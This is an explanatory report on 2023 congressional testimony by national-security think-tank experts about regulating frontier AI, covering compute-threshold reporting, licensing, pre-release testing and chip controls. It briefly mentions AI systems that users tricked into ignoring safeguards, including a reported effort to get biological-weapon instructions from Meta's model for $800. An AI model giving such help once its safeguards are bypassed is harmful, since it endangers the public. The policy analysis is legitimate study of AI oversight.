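# National-security think-tank experts' testimony to Congress on frontier AI in 2023

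## Who testified in 2023, and how testimony can influence law

In 2023 the United States Congress began to consider whether the most capable artificial intelligence systems needed their own rules. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the autumn of 2023 committees responsible for science, defence, intelligence, energy and homeland security had all taken evidence on AI. Many of the witnesses came from AI companies, universities and civil-liberties groups. Fewer came from national-security think tanks: the RAND Corporation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Some of their proposals resemble rules that governments later adopted, but it is hard to establish whether their testimony influenced those rules.

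### Hearings and closed forums

A committee hearing is a public meeting at which members of Congress question people they have invited. Members don't make decisions at the hearing, and passing a law still requires a bill, votes in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature.

The choice of witnesses is partly political. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' printed record of a hearing on 8 March, records a dispute over one witness. Ron Johnson, the acting senior Republican, had wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to appear by video. The chairman, Gary Peters, insisted on attendance in person and explained that preparations had begun a month ahead and that staff of both parties interviewed every witness. Johnson replied that the majority had no business vetting the minority's witnesses. An invitation therefore usually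 means that someone on the committee already wanted to hear that person.

Committees also frame the questions. Before a hearing on 22 June, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2023) issued a charter, a briefing paper that stated the hearing's purpose, named the five witnesses and listed "overarching questions". Each witness had five minutes to summarise a longer written statement, and members then had five minutes each for questions. The Senate homeland security committee also swears in its witnesses. Members may send more questions afterwards, and the full hearing record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes written answers from four of the five witnesses. The Government Publishing Office did not print it until 2024. For quicker access, readers use the committees' web pages, such as the Senate Committee on Energy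 and Natural Resources' *Full Committee Hearing to Examine Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, which has a video and the witness list, or the witnesses' own editions, such as RAND's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), the statement its president gave on 8 March.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was too slow for AI. In autumn 2023, he and three other senators, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later wrote that senators "acted as moderators" so that experts could challenge one another. More than 150 experts took part. The meetings were open to all senators and relevant staff but closed to the public. The hosts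 published the participants' written statements but no transcript of the discussion.

Outsiders depend on attendees for accounts of what was said at the Senate's AI Insight Forums. In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Miller (2023) reconstructed much of the discussion from interviews. Senators also occasionally repeated remarks in public. At a subcommittee hearing on 19 September, the chair, Maggie Hassan, said that a researcher at the previous week's forum had described getting instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI system for $800 and a few hours' work (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

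### The four think tanks and the calendar

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has worked on American national security for some 75 years. The federal government funds much of that work, though RAND also takes private money. Its president, Jason Matheny, testified at a hearing on 19 April 2023 that RAND managed four federally funded research centres, one each for the secretaries of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and Homeland Security (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, 2023). Matheny had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the intelligence agencies, and had worked in the White House on the National Security Council staff and in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. RAND's other witness, Jeff Alstott, had held posts in the same two White House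 offices.

CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, funded mostly by grants from private foundations. Its executive director, Dewey Murdick, had been chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. Before that, he had helped set up an office at IARPA for anticipating future events.

CSIS covers foreign and defence policy broadly and receives money from companies, foundations and governments. It takes no policy positions, so its witnesses speak for themselves, as Gregory Allen reminded Hassan's subcommittee. Allen had directed strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up to bring AI into the armed forces. His CSIS colleague Benjamin Jensen was also a professor at the Marine Corps University, according to the witness list that Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*.

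CNAS is a smaller defence-policy think tank with a similar mix of funders, including defence contractors. Its co-founder and chair, Michèle Flournoy, was under secretary of defense for policy from 2009 to 2012. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and an adjunct fellow, led both the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI programme (Shanahan, 2023, *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*).

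These careers overlap. Allen had worked in the office Shanahan had led, Murdick and Matheny had both worked at IARPA, and Matheny had been CSET's founding director. Allen told the senators that he and Alstott "just got out of government not that long ago". Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, because they may have formed their views together.

The calendar below lists the relevant appearances, including two that are less well known. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a nonprofit outside the four, submitted *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (Kitchen, 2023) to a House Armed Services subcommittee. CNAS's page for an article in The Hill (2023) also lists testimony to Congress by Paul Scharre. On 19 September, two hearings overlapped. Hassan's subcommittee met at 2:31 p.m., and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence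 began the hearing recorded in *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) one minute later. The clerks noted five senators at Hassan's hearing and fourteen at the other, with James Lankford at both.

| Date (2023) | Body | Witnesses from the think tanks | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, open panel | Jason Matheny, RAND (2023) | Synthetic biology and AI as security threats |
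| 8 March | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Jason Matheny, RAND | Risks and opportunities of AI |
| 19 April | Senate Armed Services Committee, cybersecurity subcommittee | Jason Matheny, RAND | AI in Defense Department operations |
| 22 June | House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology | Jason Matheny, RAND; Dewey Murdick, CSET | AI innovation and the national interest |
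| 18 July | House Armed Services Committee, cyber and innovation subcommittee | Klon Kitchen, AEI | AI on the battlefield |
| 7 September | Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources | Anna Puglisi, CSET | Advances in AI and the Energy Department's role |
| 19 September | Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, emerging threats subcommittee | Gregory Allen, CSIS; Jeff Alstott, RAND; Dewey Murdick, CSET | Threats to national security from advanced technology |
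| 19 September | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Benjamin Jensen, CSIS | AI, intelligence and national security |
| 19 October | Congressional testimony | Paul Scharre, CNAS | *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* |
| 6 December | AI Insight Forum 8 (closed) | Huey-Meei Chang, CSET | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" |
| 6 December | AI Insight Forum 9 (closed) | Gregory Allen, CSIS; Michèle Flournoy and Jack Shanahan, CNAS; Anna Puglisi, CSET | National security |

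Nobody from RAND took part in either forum on 6 December. Miller judged the ninth forum to be perhaps the least balanced of the series. Of its 21 participants, two came from civil-society groups and one from a trade union, while many of the others came from technology and defence companies.

### The terms the witnesses used

Developers make a large AI model in a training run, a single computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a vast body of data. "Compute" usually refers to either the chips or the number of operations they perform. Alstott told Hassan's subcommittee that a training run cost millions of dollars and would soon cost billions. After training, the developer can offer the model through an online interface it controls or publish the model itself, after which nobody can recall it.

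A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best in existence at the time. Which models qualify changes as more capable ones appear, so the ones that worried senators in 2023 stopped qualifying long ago.

A compute threshold is a number of operations or chips above which a legal duty applies. On 22 June, Matheny gave a figure of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. In September, Alstott gave the example of a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The two are similar in scale, because 10,000 chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months.

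Much of the argument in 2023 concerned the difference between licensing and registration. Licensing requires the government's permission before an activity can go ahead, while registration requires only that whoever carries it out report it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, drew the distinction on 22 June and leaned towards registration because she doubted that Congress knew enough to write a licensing regime. Witnesses used the word "licensing" more loosely. Murdick spoke in June of licensing AI software and in September of licensing the people who use it, much as states license drivers.

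Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses, as in the $800 attempt on Meta's system. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist then at Harvard, defined it more narrowly to the House committee as work by outside experts whom a company invites and gives special access. Because companies also use their own employees, red teaming differs from an independent assessment, in which someone other than the developer tests a model for dangers.

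Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where they require banks to find out who their customers are. The think-tank witnesses wanted similar rules for firms that rent out computing power and firms that make synthetic DNA, which would have to establish who the customer is and what the purchase is for. Government capacity means the staff, expertise, money and legal powers that agencies have to carry out such measures.

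### What would show that testimony shaped a law

Testimony can influence law when a member of Congress puts a witness's idea into a bill, or when committee staff ask the witness to help with the wording. The executive branch may also act on the idea under powers it already has. In April, for instance, Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large training runs.

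Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on Hassan's subcommittee, told the three witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that it was not reasonable to expect senators to work out the details and write the bill. If he was right, staff, agencies or outside experts have to write the text, and they do little of that work in public.

Three kinds of evidence can help show whether a particular witness made a difference. The easiest to find is a textual match, where a law or order contains a specific element of earlier testimony. A match is stronger evidence when the element is unusual. For example, a threshold of exactly 10^26 operations is stronger evidence than a requirement to test large models, because the threshold matches very little of the testimony and the requirement matches almost all of it.

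Even a close match between testimony and a later law is weak evidence of influence, because so many people were proposing the same things. Murdick called licensing "a common proposal" in June. A month earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he supported it, as CNAS (2023) noted the next day. On 19 September, before any witness had spoken, Romney listed ideas he had already heard elsewhere: an international agreement, a new federal agency, expert testing before release, and tracking of powerful chips. If Congress had enacted any of them the following month, a reader comparing the law with the testimony could easily have credited that afternoon's panel.

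Congress may also have influenced the testimony. Committee staff interview witnesses in advance and choose the questions, so a witness can end up endorsing the chair's existing ideas. Hassan said in her opening statement that she was working on a framework for safer AI, and she wanted hardware eventually restricted to running safe systems. She later asked Murdick whether research in that direction deserved federal money, and he said yes.

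Better evidence comes from a sponsor or drafter who says where an idea originated, since they were in a position to know. Joe Manchin did something like this on 19 April, when he praised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, and said that Congress had enacted many of its recommendations in its annual defence policy acts. But he named no specific provision, and Matheny, who had served on the commission, was sitting in front of him as a guest. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was vaguer when it wrote that the Insight Forums "helped inform" its policy roadmap. It was crediting more than 150 people collectively, and the roadmap is not a law.

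The strongest evidence is reporting based on drafts, correspondence, or interviews with people who saw the drafting. Unlike a comparison of texts, it can establish who sent which words to whom and whether those words were already in the draft. The people interviewed often want anonymity, and some have reason to claim credit or embarrass a rival, so one account needs support from another or from documents. Miller interviewed people who attended the forums, but the forums were for discussion, not drafting. Flournoy's recollection that technology firms pressed for the Pentagon to become a better customer is good evidence of what senators heard that day, but no evidence of who later wrote a clause.

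## RAND: report, secure and assess the largest training runs

RAND's two witnesses came to argue that the government should know who is training the largest AI models, prevent their theft, and have outsiders test them before release. Jason Matheny proposed no regulation when he spoke to the House intelligence committee on 28 February 2023. By 19 September, his colleague Jeff Alstott was asking a Senate subcommittee for the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

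### From "consider" to compulsory reporting

According to RAND's text of his remarks, Matheny's six requests in February all concerned the intelligence agencies. He wanted them to collect more information on foreign work in AI and synthetic biology, and to share it with allies. He also wanted them to give security clearances to hundreds of private-sector scientists, who could then advise the government. He argued in part that intelligence officers have very little to look for in AI, because it has no "conventional intelligence signatures" that would distinguish a harmless project from a malicious one. A missile programme, by comparison, has test ranges and fuel plants.

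A week later, on 8 March, he gave the Senate homeland security committee a list of eight actions, two of which tentatively suggested regulation. In his written statement, which RAND published, he suggested that the government "consider creating a regulatory framework for AI" after weighing the risks and benefits to national security, civil liberties and competitiveness. He also suggested treating high-performance computing hardware as critical infrastructure, like power grids and other systems that the government singles out for protection. The government might then "consider requirements" for tracking where the hardware went and what people used it for. He was firmer about AI that the government buys or develops, for which he wanted mandatory safety and security measures.

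Six weeks later, Matheny dropped the word "consider". In his written statement of 19 April to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, he proposed that the Defense Department use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, more than 10^27 bit operations for a training run, and more than 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for a model. A bit operation is a step on a single binary digit, so one ordinary calculation involves many of them.

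The Defense Production Act, passed at the start of the Korean War, is best known for letting the president put defence orders at the front of a manufacturer's queue and steer money towards production that the country needs. It also lets the government demand information from companies about industrial capacity. A reporting rule would presumably rest on that power, although Matheny did not name a section. Using the act was attractive because a president could move quickly, without waiting for a bill, but a company that had filed its report could carry on training.

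Matheny also wanted to use federal contracts. The Pentagon rents computing power from commercial cloud providers, and he wanted its contracts to require those providers to vet every customer who planned to train a large model, including customers with no connection to the Pentagon. He compared this to the Common Rule, the federal ethics code for research on human subjects, which he said already applies beyond federally contracted work. Developers with Pentagon contracts would also have to vet their customers and protect their models from theft. This approach would also avoid the need for a new law, but it would not cover companies that trained on their own chips and did not want federal business.

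When senators questioned him, Matheny went further than his written statement, which did not propose licensing models. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records the chairman, Joe Manchin, asking what Congress could learn from its slow response to the internet. Matheny replied, "I think we need a licensing regime." He wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world", and he objected to companies publishing models that others could misuse. He did not explain who would issue the licences or on what grounds. Manchin then asked all three witnesses to send the subcommittee ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days.

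Matheny opposed stopping AI development altogether. An open letter had just called for a pause, and Mike Rounds, the senior Republican, asked whether other countries would join one. Matheny thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" and doubted that anyone knew how to use the time. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity before foreign rivals stole their models.

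His testimony to the House science committee on 22 June no longer included the licensing regime. Instead, he asked that developers be required to assess risks before training a very large model, and to carry out safety evaluations and red teaming before deploying it. He also repeated his call for compulsory reporting, now with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The April figure used different units, so the new threshold is not simply a tenth of it.

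At that hearing, Matheny suggested enforcing such duties through federal contracts with computing providers. Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, asked whether it was better to regulate particular uses of AI or to restrict its development broadly. Matheny replied that the terms of those contracts "might be one of the highest leverage points of governance", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record. Ted Lieu then asked about requiring federal contractors to go through the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Matheny wanted to go further and make any cloud provider with a federal contract impose safety testing on every company that used its computers.

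RAND's written proposals became steadily more definite, but Matheny had already made his most drastic demand, for licensing, in a spoken answer in April. He dropped the word two months later, and in September Alstott brought back something very like a licence without calling it one.

### Alstott's six actions

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) wanted oversight of frontier models at every stage, from chip assembly through training to release. The first three actions he proposed roughly follow that order.

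The first action would require owners of computing clusters that could train a powerful AI to report them to the government. Alstott's example was a cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Owners would also have to provide adequate cybersecurity and run know-your-customer checks on anyone whose computation was large enough that it might be a training run. The government would therefore learn about a possible frontier model before it existed. Alstott's figure was ten times the one Matheny had used in April. Neither witness explained the change, but it would have exempted many smaller clusters while the largest ones took on more duties.

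Alstott's second recommendation was to require developers to protect their models from theft and leaks, both during and after training. He suggested applying the requirement to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By his account, such models would be several times larger than any earlier AI system, so the rule would not have covered any existing model. It would apply to people who handled the hardware as well as those who handled the code. Theft matters because nearly all the expense is in training, so someone who copies the finished file gets the model's capabilities without paying for them. They can also remove any safeguards the developer added.

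The third and most demanding action would have an independent assessor decide whether a frontier model, or its spread, threatened national security. The process would include a risk assessment before training, safety evaluations and red-team tests at regular intervals during training, and a rigorous review before deployment. If the model was not safe enough, the government could hold back its further development and release until the developer fixed the problem. Alstott thought this would save companies money because faults cost less to correct early.

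He described the power more bluntly when Maggie Hassan, the subcommittee's chair, asked how to reduce the danger from AI systems that users had tricked into ignoring their safeguards. Under what amounts to a licensing system, the government would check certain models and give "a green light or a red light", as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs recorded.

Alstott modeled the assessment on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) review of rocket launches. When James Lankford asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI", Alstott answered that the phrase was about as useful as "responsible rocket ships". The FAA approves launches that point away from people's houses, rather than judging whether a rocket is responsible. He wanted AI reviewers to work the same way, starting with the largest threats to national security and public safety, because Americans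 who disagree about values mostly agree about those threats.

The comparison is more helpful on what to regulate than on how. Engineers can calculate where a failed rocket is likely to come down, but Alstott told the senators that the sciences of explaining AI behaviour and assessing models for dangerous capabilities were "still in their infancy". An assessor in 2023 would have had to grant or refuse approval based on tests that might miss a danger or find one that was not there. Alstott did not say what should happen when the tests were inconclusive. He did tell Hassan that mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internal workings much as neuroscientists study a brain, might help. But he said its techniques would work in the long run only if they kept up with models as these grew more complex.

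There was also nobody to assess the training runs. Alstott accepted that existing agencies could handle most AI, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars. But he said no part of government had clear authority to act if someone was about to release an AI that would predictably kill millions of people. He suggested several places to put that authority without choosing among them. He advised the future agency to solve the shortage of experts "by making friends" across government and industry.

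His fourth action was a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who come forward with information. It would let companies and agencies share safety and security problems in their AI systems as they found them, and then work on solutions together. Without it, companies might not disclose a dangerous flaw in a model, because doing so invites lawsuits and bad publicity, even though a rival's model may have the same flaw. Alstott did not specify which penalties the protection would lift, and a broad version could also shelter careless companies.

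The last two actions concern DNA rather than AI. The fifth would require three kinds of business to check who their customers are: companies that make genetic material to order, companies that sell benchtop machines for making it, and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers elsewhere. The sixth would require screening synthetic genetic material above a certain length for its potential to cause disease. Alstott gave fragments longer than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length, as an example. He wanted the whole industry to use a single screening system, secure and continuously updated, which he expected would lower companies' costs.

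These rules would work even against an attacker who had never used a chatbot. They are in the plan because Alstott regarded information as the last real barrier to a biological attack and expected AI to lower it. He explained that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain the fissile material, whereas "all of our cells are the factories for a pandemic". He believed existing models could already help an attacker, though he conceded that RAND was still running its experiment on how much.

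### Why single out the largest training runs?

Many members of Congress preferred to regulate AI by its uses. An agency that already supervises cars or medicines would also supervise the AI in them, and nobody would need to regulate the models themselves. Matheny objected, in his answer to Lucas, that with the large general-purpose models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". Developers train such a model on an enormous range of material and find out only afterwards what it can do. He concluded that someone must test the model itself. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models, disagreed a moment later. He compared AI to software, where he thought it made sense to regulate the final application and not the underlying technology.

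Which of them is right depends on the harm. When an algorithm wrongly denies a patient treatment, a rule for that use can apply to the hospital or insurer responsible. But there is no regulated user when a terrorist uses a general model to design a virus. RAND's argument is much stronger in the second kind of case, which both of its witnesses repeatedly raised.

The other reason is that publishing a model can't be reversed. A company that offers its model through an interface can add safeguards later or switch the model off. Once it has published the model in full, Alstott said, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped", because anyone can keep a copy. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked Matheny how to keep basic research open while protecting national security. Matheny recommended compulsory red teaming before anyone published the largest models, since afterwards "we're unable to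 take it back". Penalties for misuse don't solve this problem, because punishing someone who misused a published model doesn't retrieve the model.

Matheny wanted rules on American companies even though the people he feared were mostly abroad. His reason, he told the Armed Services subcommittee, was that an AI-designed cyber or biological weapon would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips and chipmaking equipment. On this view, security at American laboratories serves some of the same purpose as export controls. He praised the chip controls the government had imposed on China in October 2022 and wanted strong controls to continue.

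Another witness at that hearing, Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Shift5, was less confident that the technology could be contained. He pointed out that academic papers and doctoral theses spread the algorithms, so that "at some point it is knowledge and it is going to get out there". Guarding a model, he said, would delay its spread. Matheny had made a similarly modest claim for the export controls, which he thought could "at least delay" China's access to powerful computers. A delay is useful if somebody uses the time to prepare, for example by setting up the DNA screening that Alstott later proposed. The length of the delay therefore matters to RAND's case, but neither Matheny nor Alstott gave the senators an estimate.

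Large training runs are also easier to regulate because they need thousands of specialised chips in one place, which makes them hard to hide. In February, Matheny had complained that AI left intelligence officers without a signature, but a cluster of 10,000 chips gives them something to look for. It shows that somebody is doing a very large calculation but not why, so both witnesses combined hardware reporting with checks on customers. These measures would miss a small model with a dangerous speciality.

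### Safety as a selling point

Members who were wary of regulation worried mainly about China. In June, Babin warned Matheny and the other witnesses that overregulation pushed growth overseas and let others take the lead. Matheny argued in his opening statement that the United States could instead make safety "a differentiator" for its AI industry, as it had for its early aviation and pharmaceutical industries. In his account, government standards and testing had made those products safer, so customers came to trust them and American firms led the market. A serious accident, he said, could erase the American lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power. Matheny thought this helped explain why AI companies were themselves calling for oversight.

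Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, disliked the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it gave human qualities to software. Matheny replied that engineers trust a seat belt or an anti-lock brake if it behaves as predicted, safely and reliably, in a variety of conditions. Later in the hearing he repeated a remark by Rumman Chowdhury, the AI ethics specialist on the panel, that brakes help people drive faster.

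The argument from trust works well for products that can harm their buyers, such as flights and medicine. But RAND mainly feared catastrophic misuse, such as a stranger using an AI system to design a virus. A company that buys the same system to answer customers' emails gains nothing directly from knowing that this is impossible, so it has little reason to pay extra for the assurance. Reliability has a real commercial benefit, but preventing catastrophic misuse probably has the smallest. Regulation is needed because the market will not supply this kind of safety by itself, but it may cost companies money.

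Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told the same committee how an earlier trade restriction had hurt American companies. When American rules stopped satellite makers from dealing with China, manufacturers in Japan and Europe responded by building satellites free of American-controlled parts, and they took some of the Americans' market share. The example bears on the part of RAND's plan that would limit who can buy advanced chips or change what the chips can do. It doesn't refute Matheny's account of aircraft and medicines, which concerned safety standards.

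### Controls built into chips

Matheny proposed two kinds of chip control. In April, he suggested that the government keep strict export controls on the most advanced chips but license "benign uses of chips that can be remotely throttled if need be". A foreign buyer with a harmless purpose could buy the chips, and the United States could slow them down remotely if that purpose changed.

The more ambitious idea was on-chip controls that would prevent anyone from training a large model without security safeguards. In April, Matheny listed this among "potential moon shots", meaning research projects with a high chance of failure and a large reward. He listed it again in June and added that prize competitions could speed up AI safety and security research in general, because the government pays only for results and small firms can compete without writing a grant application.

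Such a chip is appealing because it would not depend on anyone's honesty, whereas reporting rules rely on cluster owners to report and know-your-customer checks rely on providers to be diligent. It could in principle work even in a country whose government ignored American law. But the chip would have to distinguish a large training run from other heavy computing, such as a weather forecast. It would also need some way to establish whether the model had adequate safeguards, which is hard even for a team of human experts with full access.

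Hassan wanted something similar. On 19 September, Murdick told her that, to his knowledge, there was "no clear direction of how that could even be implemented". He did not think it impossible, but it raised basic research questions that nobody had yet answered.

Murdick was replying to Hassan, not Matheny, and his views were similar to Matheny's. Matheny had asked for research into the embedded controls because they did not exist. Murdick's doubt applies more to Matheny's proposal for remote throttling, which Matheny listed among steps to keep AI from bad actors rather than among the research projects. If suitable chips were not available, the government would have to keep refusing the exports or allow ordinary chips to be exported with no means of controlling them.

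### RAND's funding and its part in the executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report very large training runs. Matheny had proposed this in April. Within weeks, journalists reported that RAND had helped write the order and that much of its money for such work came from a donor with strong views on AI.

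The donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, had reported for Politico on 13 October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately.

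Politico reported on 15 December that RAND had taken "more than $15 million this year" from Open Philanthropy. The opening of that report appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden’s AI order* (2023). The reporters called RAND's researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements in Biden's AI order. Citing Politico, a 2024 letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website attributes "substantial" written drafts to RAND's senior information scientist and other staff, particularly for Section 4, which covers safety and security. Alstott had given his title as senior information scientist in his September testimony.

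RAND did not deny taking part in the drafting. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reported that its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, responded that RAND exists to research critical topics and share that research. CryptoRank's *RAND’s role in shaping Biden’s AI policy*, a second-hand account, adds that he acknowledged RAND staff had a role in the drafting but did not directly address the question of objectivity. It also describes an employee who voiced concern at an October staff meeting that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour.

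According to the Senate letter, a RAND spokesperson played down the organisation's work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. An AI researcher whom Politico did not name criticised RAND for much the same role. Liberty Nation, a conservative outlet, repeated the researcher's argument that a think tank may properly help an administration draft its own priorities, but that RAND had become an "influence operation" by acting as "the initial recommender for key provisions". This distinction is hard to apply, because officials often ask outside experts what to do as well as how to word it, and proposing policies to the government is a large part of what think tanks are for.

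RAND's acknowledgment that it took part in the drafting is better evidence of influence than a textual match between the testimony and the order. But the influence seems to have come through papers that RAND gave to the White House, and the testimony may have been little more than a public version of the same advice. The Senate letter's claim that the order "captures all six" of a senior RAND official's recommendations is also overstated. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back an unsafe model, but the order required companies to report their test results without giving any agency that power.

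The published sum doesn't show whether the money affected the advice. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in government on the security risks of new technology, and they could well have reached these views without a grant. Still, RAND disclosed little. In a notice in the written statements, RAND describes its protections against conflicts of interest, which include mandatory disclosure by staff, and promises to name the funders of its published research, but it adds that testimony "is not a research publication". The written statements of March, April and September all mention RAND's federally funded research centres, but none mentions Open Philanthropy or the grant.

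Moskovitz also owned a stake in Anthropic, one of the companies that trains frontier models. In 2025 he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. By then the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. It's not obvious which policies the stake would have led him to favor. Reporting, security and testing rules would have cost Anthropic money, because it was one of the few companies large enough to fall under them, but limits on publishing powerful models could have protected it from competitors who gave theirs away.

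A dispute about NIST began in the same week as Politico's report. The executive order had led to a new AI Safety Institute there, and on 14 December the leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about its plans to fund outside research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as signatories. Five of the six had questioned witnesses at the June hearing, where Matheny had asked the committee to ensure NIST had enough resources for its work on AI risk.

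Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described the letter as a request for details of how NIST would award and oversee its money. Politico reported that the planned partner was RAND and that the members had rebuked NIST for failing to announce a competitive process, according to a repost titled *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* reports that they also criticised the research itself, complaining that its findings were self-referential, that it lacked rigorous critique, and that researchers disagreed over basic definitions. Those complaints bear on RAND's proposals as well as its grant, because an independent assessor with the power to stop a model would have to rely on the same research.

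## CSET, CSIS and CNAS: build government expertise first

RAND's plan needed officials who could tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and in 2023 the government had very few of them. Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of CSIS spent much of their testimony on that shortage. Murdick wanted to begin by collecting evidence of harm and training people to check AI systems. Allen told senators that the agency in charge of export controls was too small to enforce them. They disagreed with RAND mainly about what the government should do first. Neither opposed regulation, and Allen's written statement asked for a licensing regime.

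### Evidence of harm

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, submitted to the House science committee on 22 June, Murdick (2023) asked Congress to find ways to get "the information we need to make better decisions". He wanted the government to track the harms AI caused and to inquire into the data and models behind high-consequence applications, such as the algorithms courts use in sentencing. He also wanted it to encourage independent auditing and red teaming, and to improve the openly available models that many developers build on.

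Murdick's main tool was incident reporting, both voluntary and compulsory. In September he told Maggie Hassan's subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that reports would show what was going wrong within and across industries. His political argument was that evidence of harm makes it easier to get anybody to act. When Mitt Romney asked how much time the government had, Murdick said it had none for this part of the work, because each day of delay lost information about harms already happening.

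He did not say what would count as an incident, who would have to report it or which agency would receive the reports. Mandatory reporting can't start until those questions are answered. If the definition of an incident is too broad, officials will get more complaints about chatbots' factual errors than they can handle, and if it is too narrow, they will miss harms nobody had anticipated.

Incident reports work best for harms that are frequent and limited. If a sentencing algorithm exaggerates the danger that some defendants pose, the error will show up in many cases, and courts can correct for it in later ones. Reports are much less useful against the danger that most worried RAND, that a model would help somebody start a pandemic, because the first report would come after the disaster.

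In his September statement, *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick (2023) proposed a separate, well-funded office to monitor for dangers that had not yet appeared. Using public information, it would track who had important research capabilities, what rival countries were funding, where skilled people went to work, and where developers were applying AI in risky fields such as genetics. He thought superintelligent AI warranted this kind of monitoring. He told the senators that such systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them, but that the government still needed a way to notice if that changed.

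When Hassan asked him about quantum sensors, which could one day detect stealth aircraft, he explained how the monitoring might work. Scientists usually see their research as an opportunity, so he wanted other analysts to examine the technology for threats. They would map the stages of development and mark the stage at which each dangerous use became possible. He preferred to publish these maps where possible, so that outsiders could criticise them. An office like this might warn the government that an AI system was about to acquire a dangerous skill, but it would have no power to delay the system's release.

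Murdick also wanted better auditors, whom he expected to find in the Government Accountability Office (Congress's own audit agency), private firms and civil-society groups. Some of the money would go to training and some to common standards. At the June hearing, Rumman Chowdhury said that new laws were already requiring outside audits of algorithms, but trained auditors were scarce. Auditors would be useful whichever kind of regulation Congress chose, since both a licensing agency and a court would need them.

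Murdick also wanted somebody to list agencies' existing powers over AI and then decide which needed adjusting, which would have cost very little. He wrote in September that, to his knowledge, nobody had finished such an assessment. The list would also have tested Alstott's claim that no agency had clear authority to stop a catastrophic release, either by confirming the gap or by identifying an agency that could act at once.

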